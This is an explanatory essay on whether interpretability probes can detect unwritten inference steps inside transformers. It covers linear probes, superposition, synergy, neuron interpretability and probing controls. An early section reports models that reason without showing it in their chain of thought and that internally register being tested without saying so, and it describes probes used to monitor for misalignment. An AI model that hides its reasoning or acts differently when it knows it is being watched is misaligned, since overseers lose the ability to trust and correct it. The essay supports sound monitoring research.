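# Can interpretability probes measure inference inside a transformer?

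## What does a probe read, and what would count as inference?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to read one property from the internal activity of a much larger neural network. Here, the larger network is a language model, which takes in text and predicts what comes next. It produces long lists of numbers at every stage of its computation. A probe takes one of those lists and guesses, for example, whether the text is about an animal or whether the verb is in the past tense. Probing is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside neural networks.

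Probing in its present form is about a decade old. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), places its heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence lengths from the layers of language networks. They found that the networks hold many kinds of information. Barez and colleagues still urge the field to be careful about what it concludes from the presence of that information.

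An inference is harder to probe for than a single piece of information because it is a step. For example, a capable model continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "eight", although the word "spider" never appears in the sentence. Did the model use "spider" as an intermediate step to reach "eight", and could a probe detect that step?

### From text to the next word

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The spider sentence comes to about eleven. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model) and carries one vector per token position up through a stack of layers. Large models have dozens of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the running vector at each position goes by the name of the residual stream, and a layer changes it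 only by adding to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

(This leaves out some rescaling. Also, in many designs the MLP block works on the stream after attention has added its output.) An activation is the vector the model holds at one layer and one token position, such as the residual stream at layer 20 above the word "is".

The attention block moves information between positions. At "is", each of the block's many attention heads computes a score for every position up to and including its own, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions. A head that puts most of its weight on "webs" copies part of the information at that position to "is". The scores depend on the activations, so the information that moves between positions differs from prompt to prompt. No position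 receives information from a later one.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to produce a vector that it adds back to the stream. The MLP weights are one likely place for a model to store a fact, such as that spiders have eight legs. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the comparisons into probabilities for the next token.

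This layout limits where an unwritten step can happen. Nothing before "spins webs" distinguishes the spider from other animals with legs, so the model can hardly represent "spider" before the last few positions. "Spider" might form at "webs", after which attention carries it to "is" and a later layer supplies the leg count. Or attention might carry "spins" and "webs" to "is", where the model combines them. Either way, the model has to identify the spider and retrieve its leg count in a single pass through the layers.

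A model can get around that limit by writing down an intermediate conclusion. If it first writes "that animal is a spider", those words become new input tokens and pass through every layer, starting from the first. This written working is called a chain of thought, and it lets people read the intermediate conclusion.

The question has become more pressing because newer models depend less on written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is far better than the company's earlier models at reaching answers when the reasoning never appears in the chain of thought. Lindsey doesn't say how large the improvement is, but the evidence is in section 6.6.4.10 of the system card, the test report Anthropic published with the model. Access to Mythos is restricted, but the result also matters for the generally available Fable, which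 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a slightly different trend, because written reasoning can become a poorer guide to a model's conduct even if the model does no more unwritten reasoning, but both trends leave more for internal readouts to catch. Earlier in the year, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) described cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 registered internally that it was in a test and wrote nothing about it. Developers now rely on probes in daily work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring,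 ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

### The linear probe

To a human reader an activation is, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put it, "opaque". A linear probe boils its thousands of numbers down to one:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, so it is large when h points in the direction of w. The number b shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of 2 gives about 0.88, and a z of −2 gives about 0.12. The researcher treats the result, p, as the probability that the property holds, such as that the animal is a spider.

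Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. Suppose a researcher gathers several thousand prompts, half of which describe a spider without naming it while the rest describe other animals. The researcher runs the language model on each prompt, saves h from the same place every time, perhaps layer 20 at the final token, and labels it 1 for spider or 0 for anything else. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce a total penalty, to which each example adds −log p if its label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if its label is 0. Confident mistakes add the most to the penalty. On a spider prompt, a p of 0.01 adds about 4.6, while a p of 0.9 adds about 0.1. This is a *static* probe, meaning that it maps activations at a fixed place to a label without changing the language model's weights or computation.

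Probes are scored on held-out prompts, which were not used in fitting, because a probe can fit its training examples perfectly without finding any real pattern. If h has 4,000 entries and there are at most 4,001 training examples, then (barring unlucky alignments among them) some choice of w and b classifies every example correctly, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip. On new prompts, a probe fitted to those random labels would score about 50%. A probe that scores 95% on new prompts has found a regularity that holds outside its training set. Researchers then call the property decodable, meaning that some probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

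Accuracy on held-out prompts doesn't establish which regularity the probe has found. If every spider prompt in both the training and held-out sets contains the word "webs", a probe that only detects that word scores just as well as one that detects spiders. A better test set includes prompts that refer to a spider without the word, such as "the animal that frightened Miss Muffet", and prompts that use a similar word without referring to a spider, such as "the bird with webbed feet".

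The recipe also depends on the researcher already having a concept in mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls this general approach concept-based interpretability. Researchers propose concepts that a network might use, then look for the parts that seem to correspond to them, but the network may not use those concepts. The paper gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network used a strategy built from Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for carried digits would have tested for the wrong algorithm, even if it scored well.

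### What would count as an inference

In machine learning "inference" often just means running a trained model. The sense that matters here is closer to the everyday one, cut down until an experiment can get hold of it: a model draws an inference when it forms an intermediate from the premises and a later step of its computation uses that intermediate. An intermediate is a value that the model must work out on the way to its answer and need not write down. With x for the prompt, z for the intermediate and y for the answer, there are two steps:

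z = f(x), then y = g(z, x)

For the spider sentence, f maps "the animal that spins webs" to "spider", and g maps "spider", together with the request for a number of legs, to "eight". The second step needs the prompt as well as the intermediate because a question about wings could have the same intermediate.

This standard doesn't require understanding or awareness, and a pocket calculator meets it by working out 3 × 4 on its way to 3 × 4 + 5. But it does exclude the shortcut. Plenty of ordinary writing puts "webs", "legs" and "eight" close together, so a model could learn to go straight from the first two words to the third. It would then give the right answer without the intermediate step "spider", so the right answer alone doesn't show which route the model took. Changing "spider" to "ant" inside the model after the first step, with the prompt left as it was, would distinguish the two routes.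 The answer should become "six" if the model took the two-step route and stay "eight" if it took the shortcut.

A full case that the model drew the inference needs four separate claims:

1. The intermediate is decodable. Some probe recovers "spider" from the activations.
2. The model computed it. "Spider" was there in worked-out form, and the probe did not assemble it from "spins" and "webs".
3. The model uses it. A change to "spider" inside the model changes the answer.
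4. The steps combine in the required order. The model gets to "spider" first, and the step that finds the leg count takes that result as its input.

A model could satisfy one of claims 3 and 4 without the other. Suppose "spider" raises the probability of "eight" whatever the question. Removing "spider" would then damage the model's answer when it is asked how many legs the web-spinning animal has, so the model does use it. But "spider" would also raise the probability of "eight" if the question were how many wings the animal has, because the model has associated "spider" with "eight" without looking up a number of legs.

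A static probe tests the first claim directly, because "decodable" means that a probe scores well on held-out data. It gives weaker evidence for the second. The prompt's eleven tokens are enough to identify the animal for anyone who knows about spiders, so a sufficiently powerful probe, practically a language model itself, could learn to get "spider" from the raw tokens without any help from the layers. A linear probe is much less able to do this, which is the main reason for choosing one. If it fails at layer 2 and succeeds at layer 20, the layers in between have probably put the information into a more readable form, which is indirect evidence about the model.

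The third claim has a more basic problem. The accuracy of a probe at layer 20 depends on the activations at that layer and on the labels, not on anything the model computes afterwards. Deleting every later layer would leave the probe's accuracy unchanged, although the model could no longer answer anything. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show what the later layers do with "spider". Sharkey and colleagues make the general point in a section heading, "Probes detect correlations, rather than causal variables, in hidden activations".

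Anthropic's audits have to distinguish a state that is present from one that affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the Mythos 5.2 system card handles this. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each audit transcript, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a choice. Scores of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence and states that are present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more requires readouts that connect the state to a concrete choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The scale is sensible, and a score in its top half is a claim that the model used the state. But the 43% is a tally of a judge's verdicts,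 and it is hard to read as a measure of effect without an estimate of how far the awareness changed what the model did, or in which direction. Anthropic offers little or no such estimate, cheema objects.

Probing every layer does not settle the fourth claim. It shows when each value became easy to decode in the places probed, but not whether the model used the first value to compute the second. Suppose "spider" becomes decodable at layer 15 and "eight" at layer 22. The two-step route predicts this order, but so does a version of the shortcut in which "spins webs" makes "spider" decodable early as a by-product and "eight" is computed later by a separate path.

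A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. If the probe finds no "spider" at layer 20 above "is", the model may have used the shortcut. Or it may represent "spider" at another position or layer, or in a form so mixed with other information that no single list of weights picks it out.

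## In what sense is the computation entangled?

A probe may find no "spider" at layer 20 because the model has mixed "spider" with the other information it holds there. The field has no settled meaning for "entangled", but here a computation is entangled if its parts can't be read or removed one at a time. This can happen in at least four ways. The directions that represent different things may overlap. Several components may do the same job, or take it over from one another. A piece of information may exist only in a combination of components. Or the work may be spread across layers and token positions. Probes work well in some of these cases and fail in others.

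### Overlapping directions

A two-dimensional space has only two directions at right angles to each other. A model can still represent three features (properties such as "spider") in it by giving each an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. The model reads a feature as a linear probe would, using the feature's arrow as the weights. If only "spider" is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, so a model that treats negative readings as zero recovers the features exactly. If two features are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

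The computation is entangled through superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This works well for features that rarely occur together, but the overlap causes interference, so activating one feature also activates others to a lesser extent (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*).

Interference is weaker in the thousands of dimensions of a real activation. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in size, so 100 unrelated features, each present at strength 1, would typically shift the "spider" reading by about 0.16, which a linear probe can tolerate. Training the probe reduces the interference further, because the optimiser tilts the probe's weights away from the features that interfered most often in the training prompts. But the same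 tilt may do harm on prompts where "spider" appears alongside different features. Interventions have a related problem, because a push along the "spider" direction also changes the readings of features whose directions overlap with it.

### Backup and repair

Redundancy helps probes, because if several components carry "spider" at once, a probe can find it in several places. But it also makes deletion experiments harder to interpret. If a researcher deletes "spider" from one of those places and the model still outputs "eight", the other copies may have been enough, or later components may have changed what they add to compensate (self-repair). Either way, the unchanged answer doesn't show that the model didn't use what the probe found.

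Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, calls this the Hydra effect, after McGrath and colleagues, and tries to remove it through training. Kerce built two small transformers with the same unusual design. One was trained in the ordinary way, on errors in the final layer's prediction. The other was also trained to predict the next token from every earlier layer, which discourages reliance on other layers for the prediction. Kerce then disabled pairs of attention heads and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. On a capitalisation task, that probability fell by 11.4 percentage points in the second model and 2.1 in the ordinary one.

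Kerce's headline range is effects "5 to 23 times larger", and the top of it is weak. It comes from 50 Winograd problems, which ask what a pronoun refers to, and there the silencing slightly *raised* the probability of the right answer, by 1.15 points against 0.05. Individual results varied with a standard deviation of 6.32 points, so the standard error of that average is about 0.9 and the 1.15 could be noise. The spread itself is more telling. In the ordinary model it was only 0.63 points, which means that silencing the heads hardly mattered to any of the problems, in either direction. (The capitalisation task had just eight test cases, so its ratio is rough too.)

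### Information in a combination

Suppose a light is off. Ann tosses a fair coin to decide whether to flip the switch, and then Bob does the same. The light ends up on if exactly one of them flipped the switch, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). How much does Ann's choice reveal about whether the light ends up on?

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit of it. The information that A carries about Y is the amount by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about Y:

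I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the light before anyone learns anything, and H(Y | A) is what remains after learning Ann's choice. The light is on in two of the four equally likely cases, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Whether or not Ann flipped the switch, the light is equally likely to be on or off, depending on Bob. So H(Y | A) is also 1 bit, which means Ann's choice alone carries 0 bits about the light, and so does Bob's. Anyone who knows both choices knows whether the light is on, so together the choices carry 1 bit.

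Partial information decomposition is a way of keeping accounts for such cases. It splits what two sources tell about a target into redundant information (available from either source), unique information (available from only one of them) and synergistic information (available only from both together):

I(Y; A, B) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

I(Y; A) = redundant + unique to A

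I(Y; B) = redundant + unique to B

For the light, the last two lines equal 0. None of the parts can be negative, so the redundant and unique parts are all 0 and the whole bit is synergistic. If Ann and Bob had both watched the light, each would carry the full bit, and all of it would be redundant.

This is the worst kind of entanglement for a probe. If a model holds Ann's choice at one position and Bob's at another, a probe on either activation alone scores 50%, however powerful it is, because neither activation alone contains information about the light. If one activation holds both bits, it contains that information, but a linear probe given only the two bits still can't recover it.

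Networks can compute with codes of this kind. *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* builds a tiny network that recognises famous full names with six neurons. Each neuron fires with strength 1 if the first name and the surname are both on its list, and the network classifies the name as famous if the total exceeds 2.5. "Peyton Ruth" makes only two neurons fire, so it is not classified as famous. No neuron stands for a particular famous person, and recognising a famous name takes at least three neurons. The network needs few neurons because their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of famous people.

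That network is handmade, but Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, got a comparable effect from ordinary language models. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some behaviour. Hewitt found two vectors that steered for different tasks, but whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task. A single vector could also steer for four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Hewitt searched for these vectors by optimisation, so the result shows what later layers can do with such combinations, but not how often a model produces them itself. It still challenges the assumption that a direction keeps one meaning when it is scaled or added to another.

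### Scattered over layers and positions

A static probe reads from one place in a model, but the model may not do the same computation in the same place every time. It might identify the spider at "webs" in one sentence and a few tokens later in another. A probe fitted at the final token would then be trained on a mixture of prompts where information about the spider has reached that token and prompts where it hasn't.

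Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured how far the effects of one layer spread. In one experiment, they skipped a layer while the model processed the prompt, then restored it while the model wrote its answer. The computation at the answer's tokens still changed, most of all when the skipped layer was in the middle of the stack. Because the model was intact by then, the change came through the internal states computed from the prompt. A probe applied only to the answer's tokens would therefore detect the effects of that earlier computation but not the computation itself.

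### A synergistic core?

If joint coding is the hardest case for a probe, it would help to know how common it is. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) looked for synergy between attention heads with a method from research on the human brain. The researchers gave models six kinds of prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a consoling dialogue, and let them generate 100 tokens. At each token, they recorded one number per head, the length of its output vector.

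For each pair of heads, the team then estimated how much information the two numbers at one token carry about the two at the next. They decomposed that information with an extension of the scheme above that covers change over time. Of the sixteen parts, they kept the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each part over all of a head's pairs to give the head a synergy score and a redundancy score, then ranked the heads on each score and subtracted one rank from the other.

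Heads in the middle layers scored as mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It also appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, when experts were compared instead of heads. Experts are parallel MLP blocks, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Public snapshots of Pythia-1B from different stages of training show that the pattern was absent at the start and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

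The interventions were consistent with this. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' next-token probabilities more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to random heads did. Adding noise to the most redundant heads lowered scores least.

In the training experiment, the team updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of half. They compared the choices using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half beat training a random half by a g of about 1.4, and beat training the redundant half by about 5.0. A g of 5.0 means the gap between the averages was five times the typical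 spread, but if the runs varied little, the difference in problems solved could still be modest. Under supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of half made no significant difference.

These heads evidently matter, but it is less clear that synergy is the reason. The random heads used for comparison came from all over the model, so the difference could be due to the synergistic heads being in the middle layers. The method's measure of redundancy is also doubtful. It takes the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about the target, without checking that they give the *same* information. Suppose the target is a record of two independent coin tosses, Ann's and Bob's. Each toss gives 1 bit about the record, so the formula counts 1 bit as redundant even though the tosses are unrelated. The record has 2 bits in all, so the equations assign the other bit to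 synergy, although none of the information comes from combining the tosses.

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of score and give formulas for its version over time. The formulas assign 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy to two independent bits that merely keep their values from one token to the next. Heads may therefore rank high partly because they vary independently of the rest. Such heads have no backup, and removing them would do more damage for that reason alone.

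Even a perfect measure of synergy between the lengths of heads' output vectors would leave out most of what a probe of inference needs. A head that writes "spider" for one prompt and "ant" for another gets the same number if the two vectors are equally long. The measurements are also too infrequent, because there is only one per generated token and the model goes from "spider" to "eight" while generating a single token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using a single number per head is a simplification and that they left out MLPs. When Zhang and colleagues scored MLPs alone in Qwen3-8B-Base, synergy rose gradually with depth and the sharp middle region disappeared.

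Pairwise measurements can also miss information that only larger groups carry. If Carol joins the example with a third coin and the same switch, any two of the three choices carry 0 bits about the light, and all three together carry 1 bit. Measuring every pair would therefore detect nothing. Zhang and colleagues found the same concentration in the middle layers on mathematical and symbolic tasks, and they say their pairwise analysis may miss interactions among larger groups of heads, or between heads and MLPs.

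### Are networks clean after all?

The case that networks are entangled grew out of work on neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers between an MLP block's two matrices. When it fires, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Researchers found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, but the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. For example, a model with two features and two neurons could set the features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap.

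Much of the field responded by training sparse autoencoders instead of trying to interpret individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was a detour. Cammarata helped to find the circuit that first served as evidence for superposition, in which an image model seemed to store a car feature in a combination of dog neurons. Cammarata now says that this interpretation was wrong, because no later neuron reads the supposed combination. Architecture also explains why the last layer of that model, InceptionV1, was messy. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the layer's neurons become easy to interpret.

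Cammarata describes neurons in language models that grow offshoots during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which looks arbitrary to anyone who sees only the end result. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many of the weaker firings one examines.

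In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported Goodfire's measurements on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons at each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

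Two weeks later Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but has a single meaning if judged by its output. They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) notes more generally that the field uses several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, and that one unit can pass some and fail others.

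This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that neurons are arbitrary bundles nobody could read, but it doesn't settle how well probes can work. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and counted how many neurons 23 open models must keep at each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. All of those neurons write to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so many of the vectors they write must overlap, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but none in the neurons, because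 having it everywhere would create too much noise. Probes usually read the stream, so they would still face interference even if Cammarata were right about every neuron.

Even if each neuron has only one job, a single job can be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that individual neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, as one would expect if a combination of neurons carries more information than the best single neuron in it.

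Philosophers have an older version of this dispute. Holists hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, and language models seem to fit this view because they place words of similar meaning close together. Sparse autoencoders suggest the opposite, that "king" is a sum of parts such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod defends holism by imagining each English word printed on its own sheet of paper, with every sheet cut into ten columns. The columns can rebuild all the words, but no column is a part of any word's meaning. Autoencoder features also look unlike basic parts, because the pressure to use few at a time can produce a feature for "women's names that aren't Lily", or one for "red circle" instead of separate features for "red" and "circle". The argument is about meaning, and a model could still compute in clear steps using intermediate results whose meanings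 are entirely relational. But it also applies to interpretability, because an autoencoder can rebuild an activation well without having found the parts that the model computes with.

### From legible neurons to a legible inference

If Cammarata is right, a researcher can look up what nearly every neuron does. That would be an advance over probes, because in the spider sentence the researcher could see spider-related neurons fire at "webs" without first guessing that "spider" was the concept to look for. Neurons are also a workable starting point for tracing circuits, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that they are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

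But understanding each neuron is not enough to understand the inference. Each neuron in the famous-names network has a simple description, but someone who had all six descriptions still couldn't tell which names are famous without the rule that adds up the neurons' outputs and compares the total with 2.5. A real model uses hundreds of thousands of neurons on a token and has many layers of such rules. It also has attention, which determines what information moves from "webs" to "is" and which a list of MLP neurons doesn't include.

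Descriptions may also fail when a model reasons, because researchers write them from text on which a neuron has already fired, and reasoning may require the model to combine things it has never seen together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on such combinations, including invented patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and on gibberish and malicious prompts. The 2.9% figure doesn't rule out such failures, because it is an average over many predictions, most of which need no unwritten steps, and a rare chain of reasoning could break without changing it much.

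Perfect descriptions would not rule out the shortcut from "webs" and "legs" either, because a spider neuron and a later "eight" neuron could both fire on that route. The routes differ in whether the spider neuron caused the "eight" neuron to fire.

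## Did the model draw the inference, or did the probe?

Looking for a causal link from a "spider" neuron to an "eight" neuron only makes sense if the model inferred "spider". A successful probe doesn't guarantee this, because the probe can carry out the last step of the inference itself.

Ann and Bob's light shows how little it needs. Suppose one activation holds Ann's choice, a, along one direction and Bob's choice, b, along another, with 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip, and holds nothing else. On a graph, the four possible cases are the corners of a square, and the light is on at two opposite corners, which no straight line can separate from the other two. A linear probe fitted to the four cases in equal numbers ends up with both weights at zero and an output of 0.5 every time, so it scores 50%. (Someone drawing the line by hand could get three corners right, for example by answering "on"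 if anyone flipped the switch. A linear probe therefore has to beat 75% before its score means much.)

A small nonlinear probe can get all four cases right with a single ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

light = a + b − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

If both people flip the switch, the ReLU gives 1 and the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Otherwise, the ReLU gives 0 and the total is a + b. The probe scores 100%, but the model stored only the two coin tosses, and the probe computed the state of the light from them.

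If a later layer writes the state of the light along a third direction, a linear probe also scores 100%, but here the model has computed the state itself. A more expressive probe can decode representations that a linear probe can't, but its success is weaker evidence about the model. Even a linear probe can do part of the computation. If the layer adds only whether *both* people flipped the switch, the probe can compute a + b − 2 × both and score 100%, although no direction in the model represents the light.

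### Combinations that nobody trained

A linear probe can even succeed on a layer that no training ever shaped. Take a neuron with random weights, ReLU(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.6). It outputs 0.1 if only Ann flips the switch, 0.5 if both do, and 0 otherwise. A linear probe that reads this neuron along with a and b gets the light exactly right:

light = 1.5a + b − 5 × neuron

This works with any neuron whose response to Bob's flip depends on whether Ann flipped too, and a random layer has many of those. In a real network, thousands of other things vary at the same time and may obscure the combination, so researchers have to test whether a probe can read the answer from a particular untrained network.

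The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes such a test on LLaMA-2-13B. The prompts were statements about where cities are. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" was true, a combination the model has no obvious use for. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could detect each property separately but reached at most 75% accuracy on the combination, so random features alone don't explain the result.

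A commenter under the post suggests interference as an explanation. Some attention heads may help carry both features, and since a head's attention weights must sum to one, the model would represent one feature slightly differently when the other is present. A linear probe needs only that small dependence, so if this is right, entangled computation can make an XOR decodable as a side effect. It is unclear how general the effect is, because another commenter tried a similar combination on a different model and got no higher than 75%.

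### What the controls rule out

John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 control task tests whether a probe is memorising. The researcher gives each word a random label and uses the same label wherever the word appears. The labels follow no pattern, so a probe can score well on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. In a worked example from Mechanistic Validity's *Representational Mode*, a linear probe on GPT-2 Small distinguishes singular from plural with 94% accuracy and scores 51% on random labels, so its selectivity is 43 points. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the model drew the inference. A probe that can't memorise thousands of arbitrary labels can still compute a short rule, such as the formula for the light.

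Description-length probing takes into account how many examples the probe needs. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels to someone who already has the activations takes 1,000 bits without a probe. With one, the sender transmits a first batch in full, both sides fit the same probe to it, and each further label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The total is about 64 bits if a batch of 50 brings p to 0.99, but about 803 if the probe needs a batch of 800 to become equally accurate. A short total suggests that the information was in a readily usable form, while a long one suggests that the probe had to learn much of the task.

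Neither control helps if the activation contains an easy stand-in for the target. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects the identity of the word, since many words nearly always belong to one category. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and other colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the probe the suspected stand-in directly and measures only what the activation adds. Shen and colleagues reverse the procedure by predicting the activations from a list of features, leaving out one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the prediction becomes. In their experiments, syntax and vocabulary each contributed something that the other didn't. This method handles many correlated features at once, but it only works for features the researcher thought to list.

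Text-only baselines test whether the answer could be predicted from the prompt's wording alone. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes a probe on Gemma 3 4B for whether a statement is coherent. The probe reached 0.79 balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) at layer 18, while classifiers given only short sequences of words or characters stayed near chance (0.5). The comparison is useful, but 85 statements give a text classifier little to learn from. The probe also scored 0.50 on the input embeddings, but this is a weak control because, before the first layer, the vector at the final token represents only that token, which is probably the same in every prompt. A fair embedding baseline would have to include the embeddings of all the prompt's tokens.

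Early snapshots of a model can serve as an untrained control. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a probe was trained on Pythia-6.9B to detect whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. It neared its maximum accuracy by step 512 of the model's training, when the model's output was still at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers stayed near chance, which rules out surface clues and overfitting. The same early gap between probe and output appeared in all the agreement tasks whose probes started near chance, so the random initial weights hadn't made the property decodable in those tasks.

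Testing on new templates catches a different problem, where the probe tracks something that matches its target only in the training data. If Bob never flips the switch in that data, Ann's choice alone determines the light, so a probe trained to detect the light's state may detect only Ann's choice. Its mistakes appear only in examples where Bob flips the switch. Similarly, a probe trained on one style of prompt may depend on anything that style holds constant, and fail when it changes.

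*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) includes one of the better attempts to probe an inferred fact. The prompt gives the lengths of two queues, such as 74 items and 21 items, and the probe predicts the result of comparing them, which the prompt never states. In a version of Gemma-9B, a probe could read a stated fact by layer 4, but its score on the inferred fact stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to perfect. A probe fitted to two templates and tested on two others reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) The delay is good evidence that the probe isn't reading a word copied from the prompt. But a linear probe can do this comparison itself, because one number is larger than another exactly when their difference is positive, and subtraction is linear. If the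 model merely brought both lengths to the probed position at around layer 16, the probe's scores could look the same. Probing for each length at every layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

A probe that scores perfectly on held-out data may still be measuring two things at once. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let T be the target property and N a nuisance, a different property that may be correlated with T, each equal to 0 or 1. If the probe's score is T + 0.8N, positive examples score 1 or 1.8 and negative ones score 0 or 0.8. Every positive example outranks every negative one, so the AUROC is 1, but changing only N still moves the score by 0.8.

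Klein measured this effect with edited texts. In one experiment, the target was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the reviewer's opinion of the food, which agreed with the target in 90% of the training examples. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B with statistically equivalent accuracy, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect in the other settings but less of it in the restaurant reviews.

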